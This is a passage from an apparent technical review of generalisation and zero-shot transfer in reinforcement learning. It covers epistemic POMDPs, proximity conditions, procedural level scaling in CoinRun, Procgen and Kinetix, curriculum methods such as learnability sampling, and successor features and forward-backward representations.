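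Training gives the agent no reason to prefer the last strategy, because once it has learned the training pictures, its first guess is always right and what it would do after a mistake doesn't affect its reward. When Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, the agent kept giving the same wrong label. Versions that switched to random guessing or a process of elimination after a mistake did equally well on the training pictures and better on new ones.

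Training can even favour the policy that does worse on new tasks. In another of their examples, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. Looking through the enclosure windows succeeds 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. Reading the map succeeds every time in the training zoos, because the robot has learned those maps, so training favours map reading. If the robot reads only 80 per cent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows works better in new zoos.

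Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't see the full state. Here the agent can't see which task it is in. They treat each test episode as a random draw from all the tasks that fit the training evidence, and the agent must act without knowing which one it got. If the agent's initial beliefs about possible tasks were right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time, but nobody has such beliefs for kitchens.

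Uncertainty about which task the agent faces is harmless if one policy is best in every task that remains possible. A policy that is best in most of them can still do arbitrarily badly in the rest. Adding random actions doesn't solve this problem in general, because the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes this uncertainty from the kind in meta-reinforcement learning, where the task really does vary and agents train on many tasks to adapt quickly. Here the agent faces a single unknown environment, and more data would settle what it is like.

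To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm, on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, LEEP did better than PPO in three games and about as well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the Maze game, PPO ended up worse than the random policy it started from, while LEEP did not. Ghosh and colleagues chose these four games because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them. They also describe four policies as a crude approximation to the full range of possible tasks.

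Mistakes are also easier to recover from in the guessing game than in most real tasks. The agent finds out at once that it was wrong, loses one point, and can try again, whereas a robot that drops and breaks a cup can't try again with the same cup.

### How close is close enough?

Skills seem likely to transfer between tasks with nearly the same rewards and dynamics, and a classical result called the simulation lemma supports this when the differences are very small. If the rewards of two tasks differ by at most *x* at each step, and their transition probabilities by at most *y*, then any policy's total reward over *H* steps differs between the tasks by at most *H*(*x* + *y*). *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) examines slightly larger differences.

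Suppose two 50-step tasks have identical dynamics and a total reward that can't exceed 1. If their rewards differ by 0.0002 per step, a policy's score changes by at most 0.01 between them, so an agent can simply reuse its old policy. If their rewards differ by 0.02 per step, the limit on the change is 1, which is the whole range of possible scores, so the lemma no longer guarantees anything.

Malik and colleagues then add a condition they call Weak Proximity, under which the tasks have similar rewards and dynamics, and a single policy is close to optimal from the starting state in all of them. They prove that finding a good common policy can still take a number of trials that grows as the smaller of |*A*|^*H* and 2^*d*, where |*A*| is the number of actions, *H* the number of steps, and *d* the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50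 features, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ trials. The result holds even if the dynamics are deterministic and identical across tasks, each task is easy to solve by itself, and the agent has a simulator that can start from any state.

The proof uses a branching tree in which every sequence of actions is a separate path. Reward differences of about 1/*H* per step are enough to obscure which path works well in all the tasks. An agent can quickly find the best path for a single task, but that may not be the path that works well in all of them, and knowing it doesn't help the agent find the one that does.

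Strong Proximity requires the common policy to be close to optimal from every state, not only from the start. A robot must be able to use the same response in every kitchen, even after someone has pushed it off its usual route. Malik and colleagues' algorithm tries each action in many sampled tasks, averages the best return still available afterwards, keeps the action with the highest average, and moves on to the next step. This works under Strong Proximity because one policy can come close to the best return in all the tasks. Under Weak Proximity, an action's average can be high because each task has its own good continuation, even if no single policy can follow them all.

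For 50 steps and two actions, the algorithm needs about two million sampled tasks per step, a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵, to come within 0.1 of the best average score with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee holds only if the tasks have the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, and the agent can estimate the best return available from any state. If the common policy falls short of the best by just 0.01, the permitted error grows by 3 × 0.01 × 50 = 1.5, which is more than the maximum score, so the result no longer guarantees anything. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting. Their negative result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that real families of tasks are built like the tree.

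Under Strong Proximity, the rewards can differ by any amount. Similar rewards are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for efficient transfer, which depends on whether the same actions remain good. Similar appearance or position can also mislead. Vereecken and colleagues describe a U-shaped corridor of five cells around a wall. Its two ends are 2 units apart in a straight line, but the agent needs four moves to travel between them. The corner next to the far end is 2.2 units from the starting end but takes only three moves to reach. An agent that treated nearby coordinates as similar situations would group the wrong cells.

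More recent theorems rely on other kinds of similarity between tasks. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) requires only that the difference between the two tasks' immediate rewards be simpler to learn than the target task, even if their long-run values differ greatly. The method re-weights source data to fit the target task and uses target data to learn the difference in rewards, so the difficulty of learning depends on how complicated that difference is. However, re-weighting cannot supply events that never occur in the source data, such as a slip on a wet floor when the robot has only worked on a dry one.

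*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes instead that dynamics and rewards vary smoothly with the context. The method uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of a small change in, say, friction, and generates artificial training data for nearby values. This should work for a slightly heavier cup, but not at the point where the cup starts to slide out of the gripper, because a tiny change in friction has a large effect there.

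Tasks can also have identical dynamics and differ only in their goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer can recover an approximate model from the agent's choices alone, and the approximation improves as the agent gets better or its goals get more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from partly random behaviour is less accurate. So a robot that can do many different chores in one kitchen must have learned how that kitchen responds to its actions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this knowledge will be right in another kitchen.

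### How much can earlier training save?

If a robot can't practise in a new kitchen, no amount of earlier training can guarantee it the best policy for that kitchen. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, prove this with tasks that have opposite best actions. If pressing the left button earns the reward in half of the tasks and pressing the right button earns it in the other half, any policy chosen in advance will do badly in some of them. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this result to agents that learn only from recorded data, and therefore aims for one policy that does well on average.

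Even when an agent can practice a new task, earlier training can be of limited use in the long run. Ye and colleagues measure regret, the total reward an agent loses during practice compared with the best policy for that task. They constructed a family of tasks in which, after enough practice episodes, even an agent that knows exactly how likely each task is will have at least one-sixteenth of the regret of an agent without that knowledge. They suspect that the true fraction could be close to 1, which would mean that earlier training hardly reduces regret. They explain that earlier training supplies a fixed amount of information, while the agent's experience of the new task keeps growing.

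The savings can be much larger when practice is short. Ye and colleagues' algorithm uses earlier training to collect a small set of policies that together suit nearly all the tasks. In the new task, it runs the policy with the highest expected score. If the real score doesn't match, it drops that policy and tries the next. This is the same process of elimination as in the guessing game, with policies in place of labels. Over *K* episodes, the regret grows roughly as √(*CK*), where *C* is the number of tasks needed to cover nearly all of the probability. Without earlier training, the usual guarantee is about √(*SAHK*), where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions and *H* is the number of steps per episode. With ten possible tasks, 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the guaranteed regret is about 220 times smaller, if constants and logarithms are ignored. Ye and colleagues also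 prove that no method can do much better than √(*CK*) in the worst case.

These results assume that the training tasks and the new task come from the same distribution, so they don't cover a move from simulation to a real kitchen. Ye and colleagues conclude that when large mistakes are unacceptable, it is safer to train in an environment close to the target than to train on varied tasks and hope the agent generalises. This practical conclusion is more reliable than the exact figures.

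*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) gives a more precise condition for the simplest kind of task, a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and there are no states. Old data about an inferior option reduces the reward lost while learning only if that option's old average reward was below the best average in the new task by more than a margin that allows for change between the tasks. For example, the best option might now average 0.8 and another might have averaged 0.5 in the old task. If averages may have shifted by up to 0.2, the other option can now average at most 0.7, so the agent can rule it out. If they may have shifted by up to 0.4, it could average 0.9, and the agent has to test it as if it had no old data. Applying this condition requires knowing how far the averages could have shifted, which can't be determined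 from the old data alone.

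## How many training tasks are needed, and how varied?

Ye and colleagues' guarantees depend on how many tasks it takes to cover nearly all of the probability in the task distribution. Nobody can calculate that number in advance for a kitchen or a video game. Researchers can instead estimate how many training tasks an agent needs in practice by training agents on larger and larger sets of tasks and testing each agent on tasks outside its set.

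### Counting levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past chasms, saws and moving enemies. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a seed, so the researchers knew how many levels an agent had trained on. They used sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus an unlimited supply from which an agent saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so it averaged 2.56 million steps per level with 100 levels and 16,000 steps per level with 16,000 levels.

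They tested a simple three-layer network and a deeper one. The figures are percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Three-layer, training levels | Three-layer, new levels | Deeper, training levels | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
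| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks nearly mastered those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network's generalisation gap fell from 33 points at 100 levels to less than 2 at 4,000, and training on another 12,000 levels raised its score on new levels by only two points. The three-layer network's gap also closed, but partly because its training score dropped by ten points. The coin is always at the far right, so these scores can't show whether an agent learned to seek the coin or just to run right. Later researchers tested this by moving the coin.

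Four thousand levels are not enough for every game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the cells around it, the same researchers still found a 15-point gap at 4,000 levels, and they needed 64,000 levels to bring it below one point.

Procgen, a collection of 16 games, grew out of this work. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained separate agents on each game, using 100 to 100,000 levels. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The standard Procgen test uses 200 training levels in the easy setting and 500 in the hard one. The researchers chose 500 because agents are just beginning to generalise at about that number, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement.

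In one experiment, researchers trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, with each level available only after success on the last. This is roughly how agents train on Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores improved. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

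In many Procgen games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the training score, even though the agent practised each level less. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to easy levels, where agents learn skills that help with harder ones. Their single-level results fit this explanation. In eight of the games, they trained agents on just one hard level, and the agents still scored zero after 200 million steps because an untrained agent almost never reaches the reward by chance.

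### Seeing more of each training task

An agent can also get more variety from the tasks it already has. A cup robot that always takes the best route from its dock sees only a narrow strip of each kitchen.

In the four-room grid world, Weltevrede and colleagues call new starting positions "reachable", because the agent could have got there during training, and new doorway arrangements "unreachable", because it could not. Exploration helps with reachable situations because it lets the agent practise in them. The researchers trained agents from 40 starting situations for 500,000 steps, beginning with random actions and gradually switching to the learned policy. Extending the switch from the first 50,000 steps to the full 500,000 barely changed the training score, but it improved results from new starting positions. It also improved results with new doorway arrangements, even though the agent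 could not have practised with them.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explain the second improvement with a small example. The goal is at the centre of a cross, and each of four training tasks starts on a different arm and has its own background colour. An agent that heads straight for the goal can learn to solve all four tasks from colour alone, for example by moving down when the background is blue and left when it is red, but this rule is useless on a white background. If the agent also wanders onto the other arms, it sees every colour with every correct move, 16 pairings instead of four, so colour no longer predicts the correct move. In their experiment, a standard agent learned the four tasks perfectly but failed on a new colour, while one that had explored did well.

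Exploration has a cost, however. To estimate the value of an action, the agent relies on its estimate for whatever comes next, and after an exploratory move that is often a situation it has hardly ever seen. Training on these poor estimates can teach it new false patterns. The researchers' method, Explore-Go, is meant to avoid this:

1. At the start of each training episode, draw a random number of steps, up to a fixed maximum.
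2. For that many steps, follow a policy that seeks out unfamiliar situations and ignores the task's reward.
3. Treat the place where the agent ends up as the start of the task, and let it carry on as usual.
4. Train the agent only on what happens after the exploration.

With 200 training tasks in the four-room world, Explore-Go agents did better on unreachable tasks than ordinary agents given the same number of steps, even though they discarded part of that experience. Another method, which explored throughout training, covered more of the grid but had less accurate value estimates and did worse on the test. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of accuracy.

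The results on Procgen were much weaker. In *Explore-Go*, an earlier paper on the method, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) saw an apparent improvement in 3 of the 16 games, slightly worse results in 2, and no significant difference in 11. They suspect their exploring policy found few new situations. In all three games that seemed to benefit, the screen changes a lot even if the player hardly moves.

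### Drawing tasks at random

Whoever controls the simulator can also choose the training tasks. The simplest way is domain randomisation. An engineer decides which properties of the task vary and over what range, for example cup weights from 200 to 400 grams, several levels of floor friction and any colour of tile. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for every property, regardless of what the agent can already do, and a single policy trains on all the resulting tasks.

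Sampling training tasks at random takes little effort, and it works well when most of the samples are useful, as they are in CoinRun. But suppose that of 1,000 random kitchens, the robot can't reach the cup in 600 and has already mastered another 300. It then spends nine-tenths of its training on kitchens from which it learns little. Widening the ranges to add variety may only produce more impossible kitchens.

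### Choosing tasks by difficulty

In unsupervised environment design, levels are not drawn at random. A "teacher" program picks them for the agent, the "student", to maximise a score. If the teacher picks the levels where the student does worst, it will tend to pick impossible ones. Many methods therefore use regret as the score, which is the best possible return on a level minus the student's return. Regret is zero on levels that are impossible or that the student has mastered.

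Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for every level, so practical methods estimate it. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores them, stores the high-scoring ones, and reuses them for training, with some preference for levels it hasn't used recently. ACCEL also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels to produce new ones. Both methods commonly score a level by taking the student's highest return on it so far and subtracting the return the student predicts. If success is worth 1 and the student has mastered a level, the score should be about 0. But if the student predicts only 0.7, the score is 0.3 and the teacher keeps reusing the level.

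Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that such errors are common. They took 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and compared the scores with the agent's success rate *p*. The score just described had a slight correlation with success and none with what they call learnability:

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*)

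Multiplying an agent's success rate on a level by its failure rate gives 0.25 for a level it solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves. Two popular estimates of regret did poorly, the second only a little better than the first, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it, so the problem was the estimates rather than the use of regret to choose levels.

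Their alternative is Sampling for Learnability. With its default settings, it runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, calculates *p*(1 − *p*) for each, and keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring levels. The agent then trains for 50 updates, with half the levels in each batch drawn from this store and half generated at random, after which the method tests a fresh set. Sampling for Learnability outperformed domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in all four domains they tried. The extra testing takes computing time, though not much in a fast simulator.

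Learnability also misjudges some levels. A solvable level that the student has never solved has high regret but zero learnability, so the program skips it until the student solves it by chance. A level decided by a coin toss always scores 0.25, even though there is nothing left to learn. The measure therefore suits tasks with predictable dynamics and a clear success or failure.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, instead keep regret but estimate it differently, and they give the level generator more frequent feedback. Their combined method consistently beat existing ones, especially in larger environments, where good levels are harder to find.

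### Predicting how far a policy will carry

The methods so far train one policy on many tasks. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, instead train several policies on one task each, then use whichever policy works best for each remaining task. The difficulty is choosing which tasks to train on. To do this, their method (MBTL) assumes that a policy's score falls linearly as the new task gets further from the one it was trained on.

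Suppose there are eleven cup weights, numbered 0 to 10. A policy scores 100 on the weight it trained with and loses 8 points for each step away from it. The average score over all eleven weights then depends on where the policies are:

| Weights used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 78.2 |
| 5 and 2 | 85.5 |
| 5, 2 and 8 | 92.7 |

A single policy is best trained in the middle of the range, and each later one where it adds the most to what the existing policies can do. Choosing one at a time isn't always ideal. If only two policies are planned from the start, training them at 2 and 8 does better, with an average of 89.1. With three, choosing one at a time works as well as any other choice.

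In practice, training also goes better on some tasks than on others, and nobody knows which until they try. MBTL handles this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the results so far to predict the score on each untried task and to say how uncertain the prediction is. For each candidate source *x*, it calculates

gain(*x*) = average over targets *x*′ of max(0, predicted score at *x* + uncertainty bonus − θ|*x* − *x*′| − best score so far at *x*′)

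where θ is the loss per step, 8 in the example. It trains on the candidate with the largest gain, tests the new policy on all the targets, updates its predictions and repeats.

Uneven training is also why a few policies can beat a separate policy for every task. If training at weight 8 gets stuck at 80 points, a policy trained at weight 9 is the better choice for weight 8, because it should score 92 there.

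Cho and colleagues tested this on ten sets of traffic problems, such as controlling signals on roads of different lengths, and twelve sets of simulated control problems, such as balancing poles of different masses. Each set had 40 to 100 tasks. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 0.606 | 0.696 |
| A separate policy for every task | 0.678 | 0.809 |
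| 15 policies, source tasks picked at random | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| 15 policies, source tasks picked by MBTL | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Source tasks picked with all results known | 0.785 | 0.930 |

Most of the improvement comes from having 15 policies to choose from. Careful selection scored about 0.01 higher than random selection, but did worse on two of the ten traffic problems. The headline result is that MBTL can match the usual methods with up to 43 times fewer samples, which is the best case among the experiments.

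Finding the best policy for each target task also requires trying every policy on that task. The policies don't learn from these trials, but the procedure does use data from the target tasks, which Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot transfer rules out. MBTL works only when the tasks differ in a single way, such as weight, because it can't measure the distance between a task with a heavier cup and one with a wetter floor.

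### Tens of millions of tasks

The levels of a Procgen game are variations on one task. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built *Kinetix* to generate far more varied tasks. Every Kinetix level is a two-dimensional scene made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls the motors and thrusters. It has to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch anything red. The generator can combine these parts into walking machines, vehicles, grippers and pinball tables. It discards levels that are solved when the agent does nothing, but it can't identify impossible ones.

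The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps on generated levels of three sizes and tested them on 74 hand-designed levels. Agents trained on small levels solved most of the small test levels without practicing on them. Agents solved a fair number of medium levels, but progress on large levels was slow and uneven.

The method of choosing training levels mattered a great deal. Sampling for Learnability beat random selection at every level size. PLR and ACCEL, compared on medium and large levels, did not significantly improve on random selection. An agent trained on randomly selected large levels did worse on the test levels than a policy that acts at random. Matthews and colleagues suggest that larger random levels are more often unsolvable and so give the agent less useful experience.

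Kinetix tests transfer within a very broad family of tasks. Its test levels are unfamiliar, but its generator could in principle have produced any of them, and the goal and colours mean the same thing in every level. XLand is a similar project in three dimensions, with agents that can adapt over repeated trials. Its tasks vary less in one respect, because all its agents have the same kind of body.

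With further training on the large test levels, the pretrained agent generally learned faster than an agent starting from scratch, although it learned more slowly on one level with thrusters and obstacles. The benefit was most striking on a level where a car has to back away from its goal to build up speed for a jump. An agent trained only on that level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The pretrained agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, which was enough for a little extra training to make it reliable. Pretraining made this kind of difference on only 2 of the 74 levels. It also adds 5 billion steps of training, although this comes to about 68 million per level when spread over all 74.

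### More tasks or more kinds of task?

The CoinRun experiments vary the number of training tasks while keeping the kind of task the same. Kinetix has both more tasks and more kinds of task, so its results can't show which of the two helped. A researcher could separate the two effects by training one agent on 16,000 CoinRun levels and another on 1,000 levels from each of 16 different games, with the same total number of steps, and then testing both on a seventeenth game. None of the CoinRun, Procgen or Kinetix experiments makes this comparison.

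The coloured cross gives some reason to think that the kind of variety matters more than the number of tasks. The colour rule would still fit the training data perfectly if we added a hundred tasks, each with a new colour and a single correct move, but it would no longer fit if we added just the twelve missing pairings of the four old colours. Similarly, a robot trained in 10,000 kitchens where the cups are always beside the sink may learn to go to the sink. Adding a few kitchens with the cups somewhere else would help more than adding another 10,000 with the cups beside the sink.

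Mixing kinds of task can help or hurt. Matthews and colleagues trained one agent to control seven simulated bodies and compared it with seven specialists. The shared agent learned to control all of them, and training with the other bodies improved learning on some, including a two-legged walker. But for any single body, it generally needed more total steps than the specialist.

Recent projects try to widen the range of tasks a generator can produce, on the reasoning that a generator with a fixed list of adjustable settings eventually stops producing tasks that teach the agent anything new. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generates tasks and levels as pairs, so that the agent's objective changes along with its surroundings. In *SPADE* (2026), a designer model writes whole environments as executable code and is trained by reinforcement learning, guided by an estimate of regret.

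More variety can also make training worse. The network may be too small to handle it. The three-layer network did ten points worse on its CoinRun training levels as their number grew, and a similar network hardly learned at all on Procgen. Most of the new tasks may be useless, as with the large random levels in Kinetix. A single policy may also have to cover tasks that call for different behaviour. Cho and colleagues found that one policy for all tasks scored lower on average than separate policies, but it scored higher on a few problems, such as a simulated running robot on surfaces of varying friction.

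Adding training levels sometimes lowers the training score at first, then raises it as more levels are added. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins to collect, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 while the score on new levels rose to 8.9. With about 410,000 levels, both scores reached 15.2.

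## How can an agent pursue a new goal without further training?

The levels of a game such as CoinRun differ in layout but share a goal. A robot faces the opposite problem when its kitchen stays the same but its owner starts rewarding it for fetching plates instead of cups. Its stored *Q* values no longer apply, so it can start fetching plates at once only if it has kept its knowledge of the kitchen separate from the rewards.

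An agent can pursue a new goal without further training by planning. For example, a robot with a predictive model of the kitchen can simulate many sequences of actions and choose the best. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning more narrowly, as producing a policy for a new reward without further training, planning or substantial computation. The methods it reviews therefore do most of their computation before anyone has chosen the goal.

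### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the assumption that the expected reward for a step is a weighted sum of features:

*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = φ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *w*

The features φ record what happened in the step, and the weights *w* set the reward for each event. For the kitchen robot, φ might have three entries. The first equals 1 when the robot puts a cup on the table, the second when it puts a plate on the table, and the third when it breaks something. The weights (1, 0, −5) then reward placing cups, and (0, 1, −5) reward placing plates. Both penalize breaking something.

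The next step is to put this reward into the definition of *Q*. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the features of successive steps after the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy, and let E stand for the expected value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[φ₁ · *w* + γφ₂ · *w* + γ²φ₃ · *w* + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · *w*

= ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum. The remaining sum, ψ, gives the policy's successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy is expected to collect. Suppose that the cup-fetching policy has successor features of (3, 0.5, 0.2) when it leaves the dock. Multiplying these by the cup weights gives a value of 3 − 1 = 2. Multiplying them by the plate weights gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than standing still and enough to show that the policy is unsuitable for the new goal.

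Successor features obey the same kind of recursive equation as *Q*, with features in place of the reward:

ψ(*s*, *a*) = E[φ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γψ(*s*′, π(*s*′))]

An agent can learn successor features with any algorithm that learns action values. These features generalise Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which in effect has a separate feature for every state.

If the owner doesn't state the new weights, the robot can estimate them by linear regression from the rewards it observes, which is a far smaller problem than learning a policy. With three features and no noise, three steps with sufficiently different feature values are enough.

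### Choosing among stored policies

Successor features reveal how well an old policy would do on a new task, but they don't improve it. For that, Barreto and colleagues use generalised policy improvement (GPI). The agent keeps a set of policies with their successor features. In each state, it calculates the value of every action under every stored policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value:

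π(*s*) = argmax_*a* max_*i* ψ_*i*(*s*, *a*) · *w*

Suppose there are two features, and the agent has learned one policy for the weights (1, 0) and another for (0, 1). It now faces a task with weights (1, −1), which still pays for the first feature but penalises the second. In its current state, it can go left or right:

| Stored policy | Successor features, left | Successor features, right | New value, left | New value, right |
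|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Trained for (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) | −2 | −4 |

The first policy would go left, because left is worth 4 and right is worth 2 under its old weights, but going left is now worth only 1. The second would go right, which is worth −4 if the agent continues with that policy. GPI picks the largest of the four new values, which is for going right and then following the first policy, and so gets a return of at least 2. Neither old policy combines these steps, because the first would never have gone right.

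The return is at least 2 because the agent could earn exactly 2 by going right and then following the first policy. GPI repeats this comparison in each later state, and each departure from the first policy can only maintain or raise the expected return.

This argument assumes exact values. If every stored estimate is within ε of the true value, the GPI theorem gives

*Q*_GPI(*s*, *a*) ≥ max_*i* *Q*_*i*(*s*, *a*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

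With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the error term is 0.2/0.1 = 2, which cancels the guarantee of 2 in the example. Errors of 0.1 could not change the choice in this state, because the best values for left and right are one point apart. But they could change later choices, and the bound allows for a mistake at every step. Ordinary policy improvement, which starts from a single policy, has the same error term.

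The theorem compares GPI with the old policies, which may all be bad at the new task. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy. If each stored policy is optimal for its own source task, then

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from *w* to the nearest source weights + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector. In the example, the new weights (1, −1) are at a distance of 1 from (1, 0) and about 2.2 from (0, 1). With φ_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and exact values, the loss is at most 20. That is little comfort, since returns in this task can only lie between about −14 and 14. For the weights (1, −0.05), by contrast, the nearest source task is 0.05 away and the loss is at most 1.

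A large enough library of policies could give a useful guarantee for every task, but the number of policies needed grows quickly with the number of features. Only the direction of the weights matters, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If the weights are scaled to length 1, keeping the loss below 1 requires a source task within 0.05 of every possible new task. For two features, 63 evenly spaced policies are enough, but three features require more than 1,600.

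In practice, GPI can be useful with far fewer policies. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated four-room space with three classes of object. The agent had to reach a goal while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The value of each class changed every 20,000 steps, creating a new task each time, for 250 tasks in all. The agent's average return was more than twice that of an agent that reused old policies by another method, and that second agent's return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. The GPI agent kept learning during each task, so the result reflects both zero-shot transfer and faster learning.

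Their second test was a cleaner check of unseen goals. The researchers trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach four target positions and also tested it on eight others. Each time it learned one of the four, its performance on all the rest improved. However, the researchers had given it the distances to all twelve targets as features, so it already had the quantities used to calculate reward on the unseen tasks.

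An agent can also learn its features. In the four-room test, agents that learned their features from data on the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than those with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active over more of the space and so gave a more frequent learning signal.

### One representation for every reward

A single network can replace the library. Universal successor features, ψ(*s*, *a*, *w*), take the weights as an input and are trained to output the successor features of the best policy for those weights. To pursue a new goal, the agent only needs to input that goal's weights. Somebody still has to choose the features, or a separate training objective has to produce them. If no feature distinguishes a plate from a cup, no set of weights can reward one over the other.

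Forward-backward representations avoid this choice by predicting visits to states themselves. They are based on the successor measure, which for separate states is

*M*(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺) = Pr(*s*₁ = *s*⁺) + γPr(*s*₂ = *s*⁺) + γ²Pr(*s*₃ = *s*⁺) + …

The successor measure is the expected number of future visits to the state *s*⁺, with later visits counting for less. Suppose a robot leaves its dock, reaches the cupboard after one step and the table after two, and then stays at the table. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the successor measure is 1 for the cupboard and 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9, for the table. Multiplying each number by the reward for being in that state and adding the results gives *Q*. If the reward is 1 per step at the table and 0 at the cupboard, *Q* is 9. If the reward at the cupboard is −2 instead, *Q* is 7.

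A table of all these numbers would be enormous. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it would have 10 million entries for each policy. The forward-backward method approximates it with two shorter lists of numbers:

*M*(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*⁺) ρ(*s*⁺)

The forward vector *F* summarises where the policy labelled *z* will lead after action *a*, and the backward vector *B* describes *s*⁺ as a destination. The factor ρ is the share of the training data in which *s*⁺ appears. If both vectors have 50 entries, storing *F* and *B* for a given policy takes 550,000 numbers instead of 10 million.

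Multiplying by the reward and adding up over all states gives

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*_*r*, where *z*_*r* = the average of *B*(*s*)*r*(*s*) over the data

The vector *z*_*r* is a code for the reward. The method uses the same codes to label its policies, and trains the policy with label *z* to choose the action with the largest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*. Calculating the code for a new reward therefore also selects the policy for it. Touati and Ollivier proved in 2021 that this policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the factorisation is exact for every code. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem in matrix form, which shows why it holds. If *M* = *FB*, then *Q* = *M* × reward = *F* × (*B* × reward), where *B* × reward is the code.

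Training needs only recordings of an agent acting in the environment, with no rewards. The program repeats four steps:

1. Draw a recorded transition from *s* to *s*′ under action *a*, an unrelated state *s*⁺ from the same data, and a random code *z*.
2. Let the policy for *z* choose an action *a*′ in *s*′.
3. Adjust *F* and *B* so that *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*⁺) moves towards γ*F*(*s*′, *a*′, *z*) · *B*(*s*⁺), and raise *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*′), because the agent did reach *s*′.
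4. Adjust the policy towards actions with a large *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

Di Ventura and colleagues call this "pseudo reward-free" training, since every random code stands for some made-up reward.

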